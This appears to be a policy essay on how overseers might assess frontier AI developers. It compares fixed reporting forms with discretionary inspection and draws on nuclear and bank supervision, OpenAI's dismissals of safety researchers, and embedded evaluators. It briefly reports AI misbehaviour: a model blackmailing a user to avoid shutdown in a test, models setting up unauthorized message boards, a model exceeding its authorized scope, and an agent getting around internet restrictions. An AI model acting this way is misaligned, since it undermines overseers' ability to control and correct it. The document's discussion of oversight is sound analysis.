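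More access doesn't always settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic set one at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and said in August that its models had not reached it. METR then spent 11 weeks inside the company. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that the pace of progress had roughly doubled by October, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, which includes values below and above the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed it, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't easily judge because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

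### Common benchmarks and open-ended testing

Like other standard questions, shared benchmarks make companies easy to compare, and other people can repeat the tests and find mistakes. A fixed test also makes it harder for an evaluator to keep changing the scenario until something alarming happens. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticized many tests of whether models scheme, or secretly pursue their own aims, because the tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions.

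In Anthropic's best-known test of this kind, researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. They closed off the harmless ways of responding one by one until a model resorted to blackmail. Transformer notes that much of the press coverage left this out. The test couldn't measure how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, but it revealed a possibility that a fixed list of questions might not have covered. Researchers could then study how likely it was.

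Open-ended testing can also show that a benchmark exaggerates what a model can do. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that all of METR's tasks can be scored automatically, that few of them penalize mistakes, and that none involves working with other agents. Real work is often messier. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Those tasks are far shorter than METR's lowest estimate of Sol's time horizon. The two figures use different tasks and methods, but Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do on real projects.

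METR's latest tests support part of this criticism. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who looked only at the coding results would have expected the models to do better. But METR's staff had to decide what counted as useful, and another organization might have been less strict.

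The main weakness of open-ended model testing, as with attempts to break into a company, is that a failed attempt proves little. If a tester finds nothing in four days, the model may be harmless, or she may have needed more time or a better idea.

These weaknesses make the two methods useful for different decisions. Officials can use common benchmarks to follow known abilities, and they should keep some questions secret so that companies can't train for them. Because the unknown abilities may be the most dangerous, the overseer should also guarantee outside testers a minimum period of access to each new model before release, with the usual safeguards removed, and let them choose what to try.

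A form can give those testers somewhere to start by including the question, "What has your newest model done since the last report that your own staff did not expect?" A company could always answer "nothing", but if it did so four quarters in a row while its benchmark scores rose quickly, an inspector would have good reason to ask its engineers the same question.

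## Can safety culture be measured?

Asking engineers what surprised them about a new model only works if they feel free to answer. That openness is part of a company's safety culture, meaning how its people treat safety when nobody is checking. The nuclear industry has tried hardest to measure it. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) traces the term to an international review of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which concluded that good procedures were not enough without a culture to support them. US investigators of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had already blamed management more than hardware.

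The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pays particular attention to whether workers can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors* calls this a safety-conscious work environment. This matters to any overseer because staff who fear retaliation will keep quiet both on questionnaires and in front of inspectors.

### How the NRC rates a nuclear plant

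US nuclear plants report performance indicators to the NRC, such as how often a reactor has made an unplanned emergency shutdown, or scram. The NRC colours each indicator green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing concern. For example, up to three unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of operation is green. Inspectors' findings get a colour on the same scale. Together, the colours determine which of the Action Matrix's five columns a plant falls into. The columns range from routine oversight to unacceptable performance, where the NRC can order a shutdown.

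This arrangement, the Reactor Oversight Process, began in April 2000. According to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), critics had considered the previous system inconsistent, highly subjective and not transparent enough. Those are the usual complaints about inspectors' discretion. The NRC responded by setting fixed indicators and fixed consequences for each colour, but it kept its inspectors in the plants.

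Safety culture has no coloured indicator of its own, so inspectors assess it through the causes of other problems. If a worker does maintenance without an approved work order, an inspector may tag the finding as a sign that the plant generally manages work poorly. Under the rules in force in 2011, four findings with the same tag within 12 months made a theme, and NRC staff then judged whether the plant was doing enough about it. The count therefore depends on individual inspectors' opinions about causes. The NRC doesn't require a good safety culture, and its 2011 policy statement only encourages one (Lochbaum, 2014, *NRC and Safety Culture*).

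### The plant that stayed green

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had green indicators while acid was eating through the steel lid of its reactor. For years, cooling water containing boric acid leaked through a cracked nozzle in the lid and corroded the metal around it. In March 2002, workers repairing the nozzle during a shutdown noticed that it moved and then found a hole about six inches deep. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the coolant, which is at about 150 times atmospheric pressure when the reactor runs.

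No indicator measured corrosion of the lid. The closest one tracked coolant losses, and this leak was too small to change its colour rating. But staff photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid in 2000, and filters in the building's radiation monitors later clogged with rust so quickly that staff changed them every few days instead of about once a month. Staff dealt with both problems without finding the source of the rust. In its own review afterwards, the operator admitted that managers had put production ahead of safety.

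The inspectors did no better, although the NRC had staff with offices at the plant. An NRC task force found that the agency had failed to put together information it already had. In 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked operators to check theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator wanted more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until February 2002. The agency's Inspector General concluded that the NRC made this decision largely to save the operator money.

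Davis-Besse is as much an argument against relying on inspectors as against relying on indicators, though it is often cited for the latter. An inspector who sees a worker change a rusty filter may not recognize a problem unless someone tells her that the last one stayed clean for a month. After the incident, the NRC added steps to help its inspectors detect weaknesses in safety culture.

### What the NRC changed in 2025 and 2026

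The NRC has since decided to inspect less. The changes are its largest since the Reactor Oversight Process began. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes most of them, and the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) is the source for the change to the tags.

| Part of the process | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Items that inspectors sample | Usually an average number set for each procedure | The minimum number, since July 2025 |
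| Routine safety inspection at a typical two-reactor plant | 2,012 hours a year | About 38% less |
| Engineering inspection | 280 hours a year on average | 175 hours every three years |
| Team review of how a plant finds and fixes its own problems | Four people every two years | Two people every three years |
| Checking the indicators that plants report | A separate procedure | Part of other inspections |
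| Tags for underlying causes | Detailed | Broad areas only, such as human performance |

At least two resident inspectors stay at every plant. Based on survey results and the industry's record, NRC staff also recommended spending fewer hours reviewing boric acid corrosion, which caused the damage at Davis-Besse.

The NRC's main reason for the cuts is that plants have become safer. The average number of indicators worse than green was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. Much of this improvement is probably real, since scrams have roughly halved since the early 2000s and events that brought a reactor closer to serious damage have fallen by about 60%. The indicators alone would be weaker evidence, because plants could have learned to keep them green. It's less clear that a good record justifies less inspection, since Davis-Besse had a good record too and inspections may have helped to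 produce the improvement.

The NRC originally planned to develop better indicators before cutting the inspections they would make unnecessary. It dropped this plan after the industry replied that NRC staff could use existing plant data without new indicators. The inspection cuts therefore don't show that indicators can replace inspectors.

The argument over tags bears more directly on whether culture can be measured. An NRC commissioner who voted to drop the detailed tags said they were subjective and often took a lot of effort on issues that mattered little for safety. Broad tags should be easier to apply consistently, but they give officials less information. The tag "human performance" covers workers who skip a step because they were poorly trained and those who skip it because a manager is hurrying them, and only the second case suggests that production comes before safety. Another commissioner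 asked staff to work out suitable thresholds before any further simplification.

### A survey of 63 nuclear plants

In the summer of 2010, Morrow and colleagues invited about 100 randomly chosen workers at each plant to rate statements about safety culture, such as that nuclear safety takes priority over production goals, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). About 48% responded, which gave 2,876 usable sets of answers from 63 sites, or 97% of US plants. The researchers reduced the original 110 statements to 60, sorted them into nine groups, such as questioning attitude and willingness to raise concerns, and calculated an average score for each site.

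They then compared the scores with 11 measures of performance in the same year and the next. A correlation of −1 would mean that problems fell in exact proportion as scores rose, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

| Performance measure | Correlation with survey score, 2010 | Correlation with survey score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Inspection findings about how the plant finds and fixes problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
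| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Safety concerns that staff took to the NRC | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 (not significant) | −0.30 |
| Staff injuries | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

Across all 11 measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations were statistically significant, where chance would produce about one. The significant ones ranged from −0.26 to −0.45. Culture scores seem to be related to safety, but they account for only about 7% to 20% of the variation between plants on these measures, so many plants with good scores must have done worse than plants with poor ones.

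The study can't show that culture caused the results. Staff at a plant that has just had several emergency shutdowns have a reason to rate it badly. The correlations with the following year's results help a little, but a plant with problems in 2010 may still have had them in 2011. Morrow and colleagues surveyed each plant only once, and they don't know whether the results apply to other industries. Their data came from the nuclear industry's own safety institute, where one of the three authors worked, and the other two worked for the NRC.

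Survey questions about whether colleagues promptly report problems were more informative than questions about respondents' own attitudes. People tend to rate their own attitudes highly. Nearly everyone agreed with statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", which averaged 6.54 out of 7, and the answers were related to hardly any of the performance measures. A survey of AI developers should therefore ask staff mainly about what happens around them.

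The study also didn't find a score that separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one. Morrow and colleagues note that organizations with quite different cultures may be equally safe. An overseer of five AI developers couldn't find such a score either, because with so few companies even a correlation of −0.8 between survey scores and incidents could easily be due to chance.

### What AI developers have to do

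AI has no industry-wide survey like the nuclear one. The closest thing to a count of worried staff may be a July 2026 open letter calling for slower AI development. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a signatory, Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, who put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier developers. The signatories were willing to speak in public, so their number is weak evidence of how many staff are afraid to.

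Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to promoting "a healthy risk culture". Signs of this include leaders who explain the company's safety framework to staff, freedom to challenge decisions about risk, and enough independence for the people who assess risk. Other signs are anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that people actively use. A company could put the survey results and the number of internal reports on a form, but not how free its staff are to challenge a decision.

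Whistleblowing laws also produce things to count, and they set deadlines that officials can check from records. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must give its safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally, send each person who files a report an update at least once a month, and pass the reports to its officers and directors every quarter. Starting in 2027, the state's attorney general must publish yearly totals of the reports the state receives. The EU's whistleblowing directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of that Act, gives companies seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to respond.

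A published policy is even easier to check. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. This counted in OpenAI's favour, but nobody could learn from it how the company would treat the next employee who complained.

### Few reports can mean safety or fear

The number of concerns that staff report depends on how many problems they notice and how willing they are to speak. Suppose employees at company A notice 40 problems in a year and report 75% of them, while employees at company B notice 200 and report 5%. Company A then has 30 reports and company B has 10. On a form that counts reports, B looks three times as safe, although its staff noticed five times as many problems.

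Other traces of culture are just as ambiguous.

| What a company reports | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation | What an inspector could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few concerns | Staff saw few problems | Staff are afraid, or think that reporting is pointless | Find out who noticed past incidents early and what they did |
| Many concerns | Staff trust the channel | The company has many problems | Read a random sample of reports |
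| Quick replies | Managers take concerns seriously | Managers close cases without investigating | Follow up closed cases with the people who reported them |
| A high survey score | Staff feel free to speak | Staff doubt that the survey is anonymous | Hold private interviews |

Where people take their concerns also matters. In the nuclear survey, plants where staff saw less of a questioning attitude among colleagues had more complaints to the NRC, with correlations of −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011. Morrow and colleagues suggest that workers may go to the regulator when they lose confidence in the plant's own procedures. A form for AI developers should count internal and external reports separately, because if internal reports fall while external ones rise, staff probably still have concerns.

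Past incidents offer a more direct check. For the unauthorized message boards that OpenAI's models set up before the Hugging Face attack, an inspector could ask who noticed them at the time, whether they reported them, and what happened next. If she did the same for 20 incidents and found that staff had noticed ten of them early but reported only two, the reporting rate would be roughly 20%. That rate could be recorded on a standard form, but someone would first have to find the staff who noticed the other eight incidents and didn't report them.

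### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Wang. The dispute that followed shows that counting dismissals would settle little. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside team from METR and Redwood Research. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

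Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property and called the stated reasons a pretext. Both accounts appear in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report by NPR. Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her over access to an executive's email, and that she had once needed this access for work and had asked the company to remove it.

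OpenAI replied that all three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Its statement, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces, referred to "a significant breach of trust" that the researchers' public letter had not described. OpenAI also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

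A Wall Street Journal investigation, which also ran in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reported that OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about its model designs. In September its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI said it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denied leaking confidential information to reporters, and all three researchers denied giving any to outsiders.

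If a form had asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone that quarter for raising a safety concern, the company would have answered no, and at least two of the three people it dismissed would have answered yes. An official with only the form would have had to choose whom to believe. An inspector could have read the leak investigation file, looked at the policies the three allegedly broke, and checked whether OpenAI had treated other employees who used Signal the same way. That might not have established the company's motives, but it would have shown whether its account was consistent.

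Even if OpenAI had good reasons, its actions could still affect the culture, because colleagues who don't know those reasons may conclude that talking to outsiders is dangerous. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak" and worried about searches of their phones, according to CNBC (2026). This evidence is second-hand and comes from someone in dispute with OpenAI, which contests the account. Mowshowitz observed at the time that people still at OpenAI had not commented. They might have been afraid, agreed with the company, or preferred to stay out of the argument.

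This kind of fear would weaken inspections as well as forms. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". The law may not reassure them, because SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act, but its wording doesn't cover a conversation with a private evaluator such as METR. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors. An official could easily check whether a company has such rules, and an evaluator could refuse to start work without them.

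OpenAI has since said that it ran a pilot with embedded evaluators from METR and Redwood. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers and to keep the pause on the company's models in place until independent oversight exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

A regular anonymous survey, run by someone outside the company, could have shown whether the dismissals changed how staff behave. Suppose 400 employees answer in September and 400 in November, and the share who say colleagues would report a serious concern falls from 80% to 65%. A drop that large would almost certainly not be chance. In a safety team of 20 people, the same drop would mean three had changed their minds, which could easily be chance, and a manager might guess who they were. The overseer would learn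 more about such a team from private interviews, provided the company couldn't find out who said what.

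## Can the quality of a developer's decisions be rated?

Staff who speak freely make a company safer only if its leaders weigh what they hear. Suppose a developer's rules require its head of safety to read the test results and approve every launch. On a standard form, the company can report that this rule exists and attach a copy. It can also report whether it followed the rule at its last launch, and an auditor can compare the date of the signature with the date of the launch. Neither answer shows how well the head of safety weighed the evidence. The answers would be the same whether she questioned the testers for two days or signed a 90-page report ten minutes after it arrived.

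A timestamp would show that someone signed off after ten minutes, but not that a two-day review asked bad questions. Meeting minutes are also less helpful than they look, because a company knows that officials or a court may read them one day. It therefore has a reason to record that the board "discussed the risks" and leave out the argument. If officials graded minutes, companies would probably write better minutes without making better decisions.

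### Why results are a poor guide

An overseer who instead judged decisions by their outcomes would need years to collect even weak evidence. Suppose each launch by a careful developer has a 5% chance of causing a serious incident, and each launch by a careless one has a 15% chance. After ten launches, the careful developer has a 40% chance of at least one incident, and the careless developer has a 20% chance of none. At two flagship launches a year, ten launches take five years.

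Knowing the result also distorts an inspector's judgment. An inspector who reads the file on a launch that went wrong will find warning signs, because every file contains a few. To avoid this, an overseer could give a second inspector the file as it stood on the day of the decision, without telling her the result, and ask what she would have done. This works for obscure internal decisions but not for widely reported launches.

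### How bank supervisors rate managers

US bank supervisors have been rating managers' judgment since the late 1970s. Their rating system, now called CAMELS, includes a separate score for management, based on how well a bank's directors and managers identify, measure, monitor and control its risks. Under rules adopted in 1996, examiners give management special consideration when they set the overall rating, which isn't an average of the component scores. A poor management score can therefore lower the overall rating of a bank whose finances look sound.

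The Federal Reserve introduced a separate system for the largest bank holding companies in 2018. It grades capital, liquidity, and "governance and controls", which includes the work of the board, senior managers and internal auditors. The grades are "broadly meets expectations", "conditionally meets expectations", "deficient-1" and "deficient-2". Under the original rules, a single deficient grade meant that a firm was not considered "well managed", which limited its freedom to buy other companies and enter new lines of business.

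The studies of bank failures described earlier suggest that examiners' overall ratings contain information. It is harder to say how much of it comes from judging managers, because examiners already know a bank's results when they rate its management. A management rating of 4 at a bank with heavy losses may add no information beyond the losses themselves.

Silicon Valley Bank's management rating fell while its capital was still above the required level. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress in March 2023 that in the summer of 2022 supervisors had lowered the bank's management rating to "fair" and rated its governance and controls deficient-1. The bank failed in March 2023. Examiners had identified the right weakness, but only after the bank had roughly tripled in size, and nobody fixed the problem in time despite the poor ratings.

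Critics object that such ratings are subjective, and state and federal examiners of the same banks disagreed more about management than about any other component. The ratings are also confidential, so a bank can't easily show that examiners treated a rival more leniently.

### Tying supervision to financial risk

US regulators have since moved toward the critics' position. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve changed its rating system for large firms so that a firm no longer loses its "well managed" status for a single deficient-1 grade, though it still does for two such grades or one deficient-2. In principles published the same month, it told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not be distracted by procedures and paperwork. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had proposed a similar change in October 2025, which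 would define unsafe practices largely by the material harm those practices could do to a bank's finances. The looser April 2026 guidance on model inventories follows the same approach.

Supporters of the change, including Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair, argue that many large banks had failed the governance rating while meeting expectations for capital and liquidity. They say examiners were giving too much weight to process. Barr, who stayed on as a governor, objected that the change would let firms with serious management weaknesses count as well managed. Based on the grades he described to Congress, Silicon Valley Bank would have kept its "well managed" status under the new rule.

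Both sides have a point, but the reform would be hard to copy for AI. A bank supervisor who pays less attention to governance can still watch capital and liquidity, but frontier AI has no equally accepted measure. An official told to concentrate on "material safety risk" would still have to decide what is material, and would often have to rely on the developer's own judgment. The critics' complaint about paperwork also applies to AI. If inspectors give a missing signature the same weight as a badly reasoned launch, companies will learn to collect signatures.

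### "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how examiners at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York learn about a bank's judgment. Members of the supervisory team do much of this in ordinary meetings by asking managers about recent decisions. For example, they might ask "How did you get comfortable with that decision?", or how the manager gathered the information and what analysis the manager did.

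The question is useful because the manager can't answer it with "yes". He has to say what first made him uncomfortable and what changed his mind, and the examiner can check both. If he says a test result reassured him, she can ask when he received it. If it arrived a week after he approved the product, something else must have reassured him.

Examiners often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem. Suppose a developer's head of research says the company delayed a launch because a model failed a test, the head of product says there weren't enough chips, and the head of security hadn't heard about the delay. Even if all three are honest, their answers suggest that the company never settled why it was waiting, so it may not know when to launch. Matching answers prove less, because colleagues can agree on a story beforehand.

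The teams also pay particular attention to reports written for senior managers and the board, which show what information the decision-makers had. Suppose a developer's testers write that a model exceeded its instructions in 14 of 200 runs. The summary for executives says "in some runs", and the board paper says that testing "identified areas for improvement". The board may have decided sensibly based on what it read. The mistake was in the summaries, and an inspector would find it only by comparing all three documents.

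It also helps to know what the company stood to gain. When the New York Fed reorganized its teams in 2011, after the financial crisis, it assigned some examiners to understand how each firm makes money and what risks that strategy creates. The teams had previously focused more narrowly on risk management and controls. An inspector at an AI developer would similarly want to know whether a rival was about to launch, or whether the sales team had already promised the model to a customer.

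These conversations leave a lot to the examiner's judgment, but the New York Fed limits how much any one person can sway the findings. A formal examination starts with a memo setting out its purpose and questions, and colleagues and managers review each stage. When a less formal inquiry could lead to enforcement, other supervisors also vet its findings. The Fed then tracks whether the firm fixes the problems identified.

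This kind of supervision takes many people. Eisenbach and colleagues report that in 2014 each of the largest firms had about 12 supervisors assigned directly to it, plus nine risk specialists. At that ratio, five AI developers would need about 105 staff. The direct teams spent only about 13% of their time on formal examinations of individual firms and about 60% on routine monitoring and other work. An inspector who came only for a launch review would miss the day-to-day contact through which supervisors learn which answers are unusual for a firm. However, Eisenbach and colleagues all worked at the New York Fed, and they describe these methods without testing how well they work.

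### The release that OpenAI shelved

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. The table shows what a form could record about such a decision and what an inspector might ask.

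| What a form would record | What an inspector would ask |
|---|---|
| The decision, its date and the planned release date | Who first suggested waiting, and how long did it take for others to agree? |
| The officer who made the decision | Who wanted to go ahead, and what was their best argument? |
| The tests, with the number of runs and failures | Did you decide how many failures were too many before or after you saw the results? |
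| Whether the company's safety framework required a delay | Would you have waited if it hadn't? |
| Whether staff may still use the model, and for what | Why is it safe enough for them and not for customers? |
| The conditions for a later release | How will you know that the model has improved and hasn't just learned to recognize the test? |

The earlier GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its authorized target in the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack. An inspector would also want to know whether the newer model failed that same test or a different one. If the test was different, she would ask whether OpenAI had since run it on Astra, which customers were already using.

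She would also ask how much the test results influenced the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A few days before the report, OpenAI had said it would pause much of its work with its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. If the pause would have delayed the model anyway, the decision is weaker evidence of how the company responds to a bad test, but the entries on the form would be the same.

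An inspector would learn more by asking for a list of every launch the company approved that year and examining one at random than by reviewing its decision to shelve a model that didn't stay within its limits. Shelving the model may well have been good judgment, but companies are happy to discuss decisions like that. Approvals are the decisions most likely to have been swayed by commercial pressure, and if the random choice is a minor update, the company won't have prepared a presentation about it.

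An overseer could turn the answers into a rating by having two inspectors separately score each decision on a few fixed points. These might include whether unwelcome evidence reached the person deciding, and whether the company had written down in advance what would change its decision. A score is worth keeping when both inspectors agree on it. If they disagree, the overseer should keep both sets of reasons, because averaging a 2 and a 4 hides that one inspector saw something serious.

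### What embedded evaluators can see

Evaluators need access inside the company to ask these questions. In September 2026, Anthropic promised embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first evaluator. Tom's Guide reports that the evaluators are supposed to be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. According to Reuters, what Faculty could see and how it would report were still under discussion in October.

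OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of them, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluate AI models. The fourth, Goodfire, specializes in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to explain what it does.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may talk to |
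| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests missed | One training run; the scope of a planned study of monitoring is still open |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

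Within its one training run, METR can set its own priorities and change direction as it learns, so this part of the work resembles discretionary inspection. But according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo's team can see code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

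The fullest account of such terms is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those approved will work on site with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

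All four projects study models, tests or monitoring. As Mowshowitz points out, none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, although that is the part of decision-making an outsider could most easily verify from records. The nearest thing to such a check is a follow-up of about eight weeks that OpenAI and Transluce plan for early 2027. It should include information on how test results influence release decisions, which an inspector would need to know about GPT-6.1 Astra.

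### Conversations that need the company's confirmation

Under the terms of Apollo's agreement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction matters a great deal for judging decisions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

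This rule may matter little for claims about a model's behaviour, since Apollo can often run a test, but the conversation may be the only evidence for a claim about a decision. Suppose an executive says he approved a launch because the company had already promised investors a date. No log contains that reason, so Apollo could publish it only with OpenAI's confirmation. A fair argument for the rule is that people misremember and outsiders misunderstand, as METR's team at first did in the Hugging Face investigation. But a company can correct mistakes without a veto, for example by publishing its own version next to the evaluator's.

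Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on the approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about her managers is unlikely to continue on those terms, especially since OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally.

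Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages show what people thought before they knew how a decision would turn out. An executive interviewed in December may sincerely remember having doubts in September, but the messages would show whether he expressed any. They also contain personal remarks and trade secrets, so a company has reasons to refuse open access. An evaluator could instead ask for all messages about one launch over two weeks.

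### Who controls the findings

The companies' main worry is that evaluators could carry secrets to their rivals. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. The precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it was asking only for the removal of confidential information, not for approval of whole reports.

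Some legitimate trade secrets are also evidence of how well a company manages risk. A description of how it trained a model to respect its limits could help a competitor, but readers need that description to judge whether the training was adequate. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may redact confidential evidence but may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public won't see its findings on the models outsiders know least about. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a government supervisor could reasonably ask for them too.

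Evaluation at Anthropic raises a different problem, a financial conflict of interest. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Even if the staff of Faculty, Accenture's subsidiary, are honest, a harsh verdict on Anthropic's executives could cost Accenture more than the evaluation fee.

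OpenAI defends this as a beginning. It told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, says the access lets assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research treats its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential. Mowshowitz is glad the projects are happening, because nobody forced OpenAI to agree to them, but he concludes they don't meet Altman's promise.

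Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants outside evaluators to watch a company as a whole, because many of the worst risks come from decisions made long before a launch, such as how to set up a training run. The evaluators would read the company's Slack, sit in its cafeteria and ask to speak with executives. He prefers private evaluators to officials partly because he thinks staff would stop talking if government agents joined their channels. Leicht accepts that private evaluators could be captured too, but expects the risk to shrink if government requires companies to give them access.

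In the meantime, evaluators can report some simple facts about how a company responds to awkward questions. Transluce has promised to publish what extra access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. An overseer could require every embedded evaluator to report the same things on a form. A short list of refusals might only mean that the evaluator avoided making requests it expected the company to decline, so the form should also cover what the evaluator wanted to see but did not request.

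## When should an indicator move from inspection to a form, or back?

An evaluator's list of refused requests could move from inspection to a form. Other indicators could follow as overseers learn what to ask, though some should later move back to inspection.

An indicator is ready for a form when inspectors' open-ended questions reveal little more than a fixed question would. One reason may be that inspectors have agreed on a definition. Once they all mean the same thing by human review of code, for example, a company can apply that definition without them. Automatic logging also helps. If the company's software records who opened each change and for how long, nobody has to ask the engineers. Repeated findings are another reason to use a form. If inspectors find at four of five companies that former employees can still log in, they can start asking all five for the number of such accounts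 every quarter.

An indicator should move from a form back to inspection when officials can no longer learn much about risk from the reported value. The indicator may have become a worse proxy, as training compute does when better methods get more capability from less of it. Companies may have learned to game the figure, or the values may have bunched near the maximum, as benchmark scores do when the best models improve. A new way of building AI can also make a question impossible to answer sensibly. If developers began to sell models that kept learning from every conversation, they could not correctly answer a question about when training ended. An inspector would have to find out what the companies were doing before anyone could write a better question.

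### How liquidity questions became a daily form

US banking has already moved its assessment of liquidity, a bank's ability to pay what it owes on time, from inspection to a form. A bank with plenty of good loans can still fail within days if depositors want their money back and it can't sell the loans fast enough.

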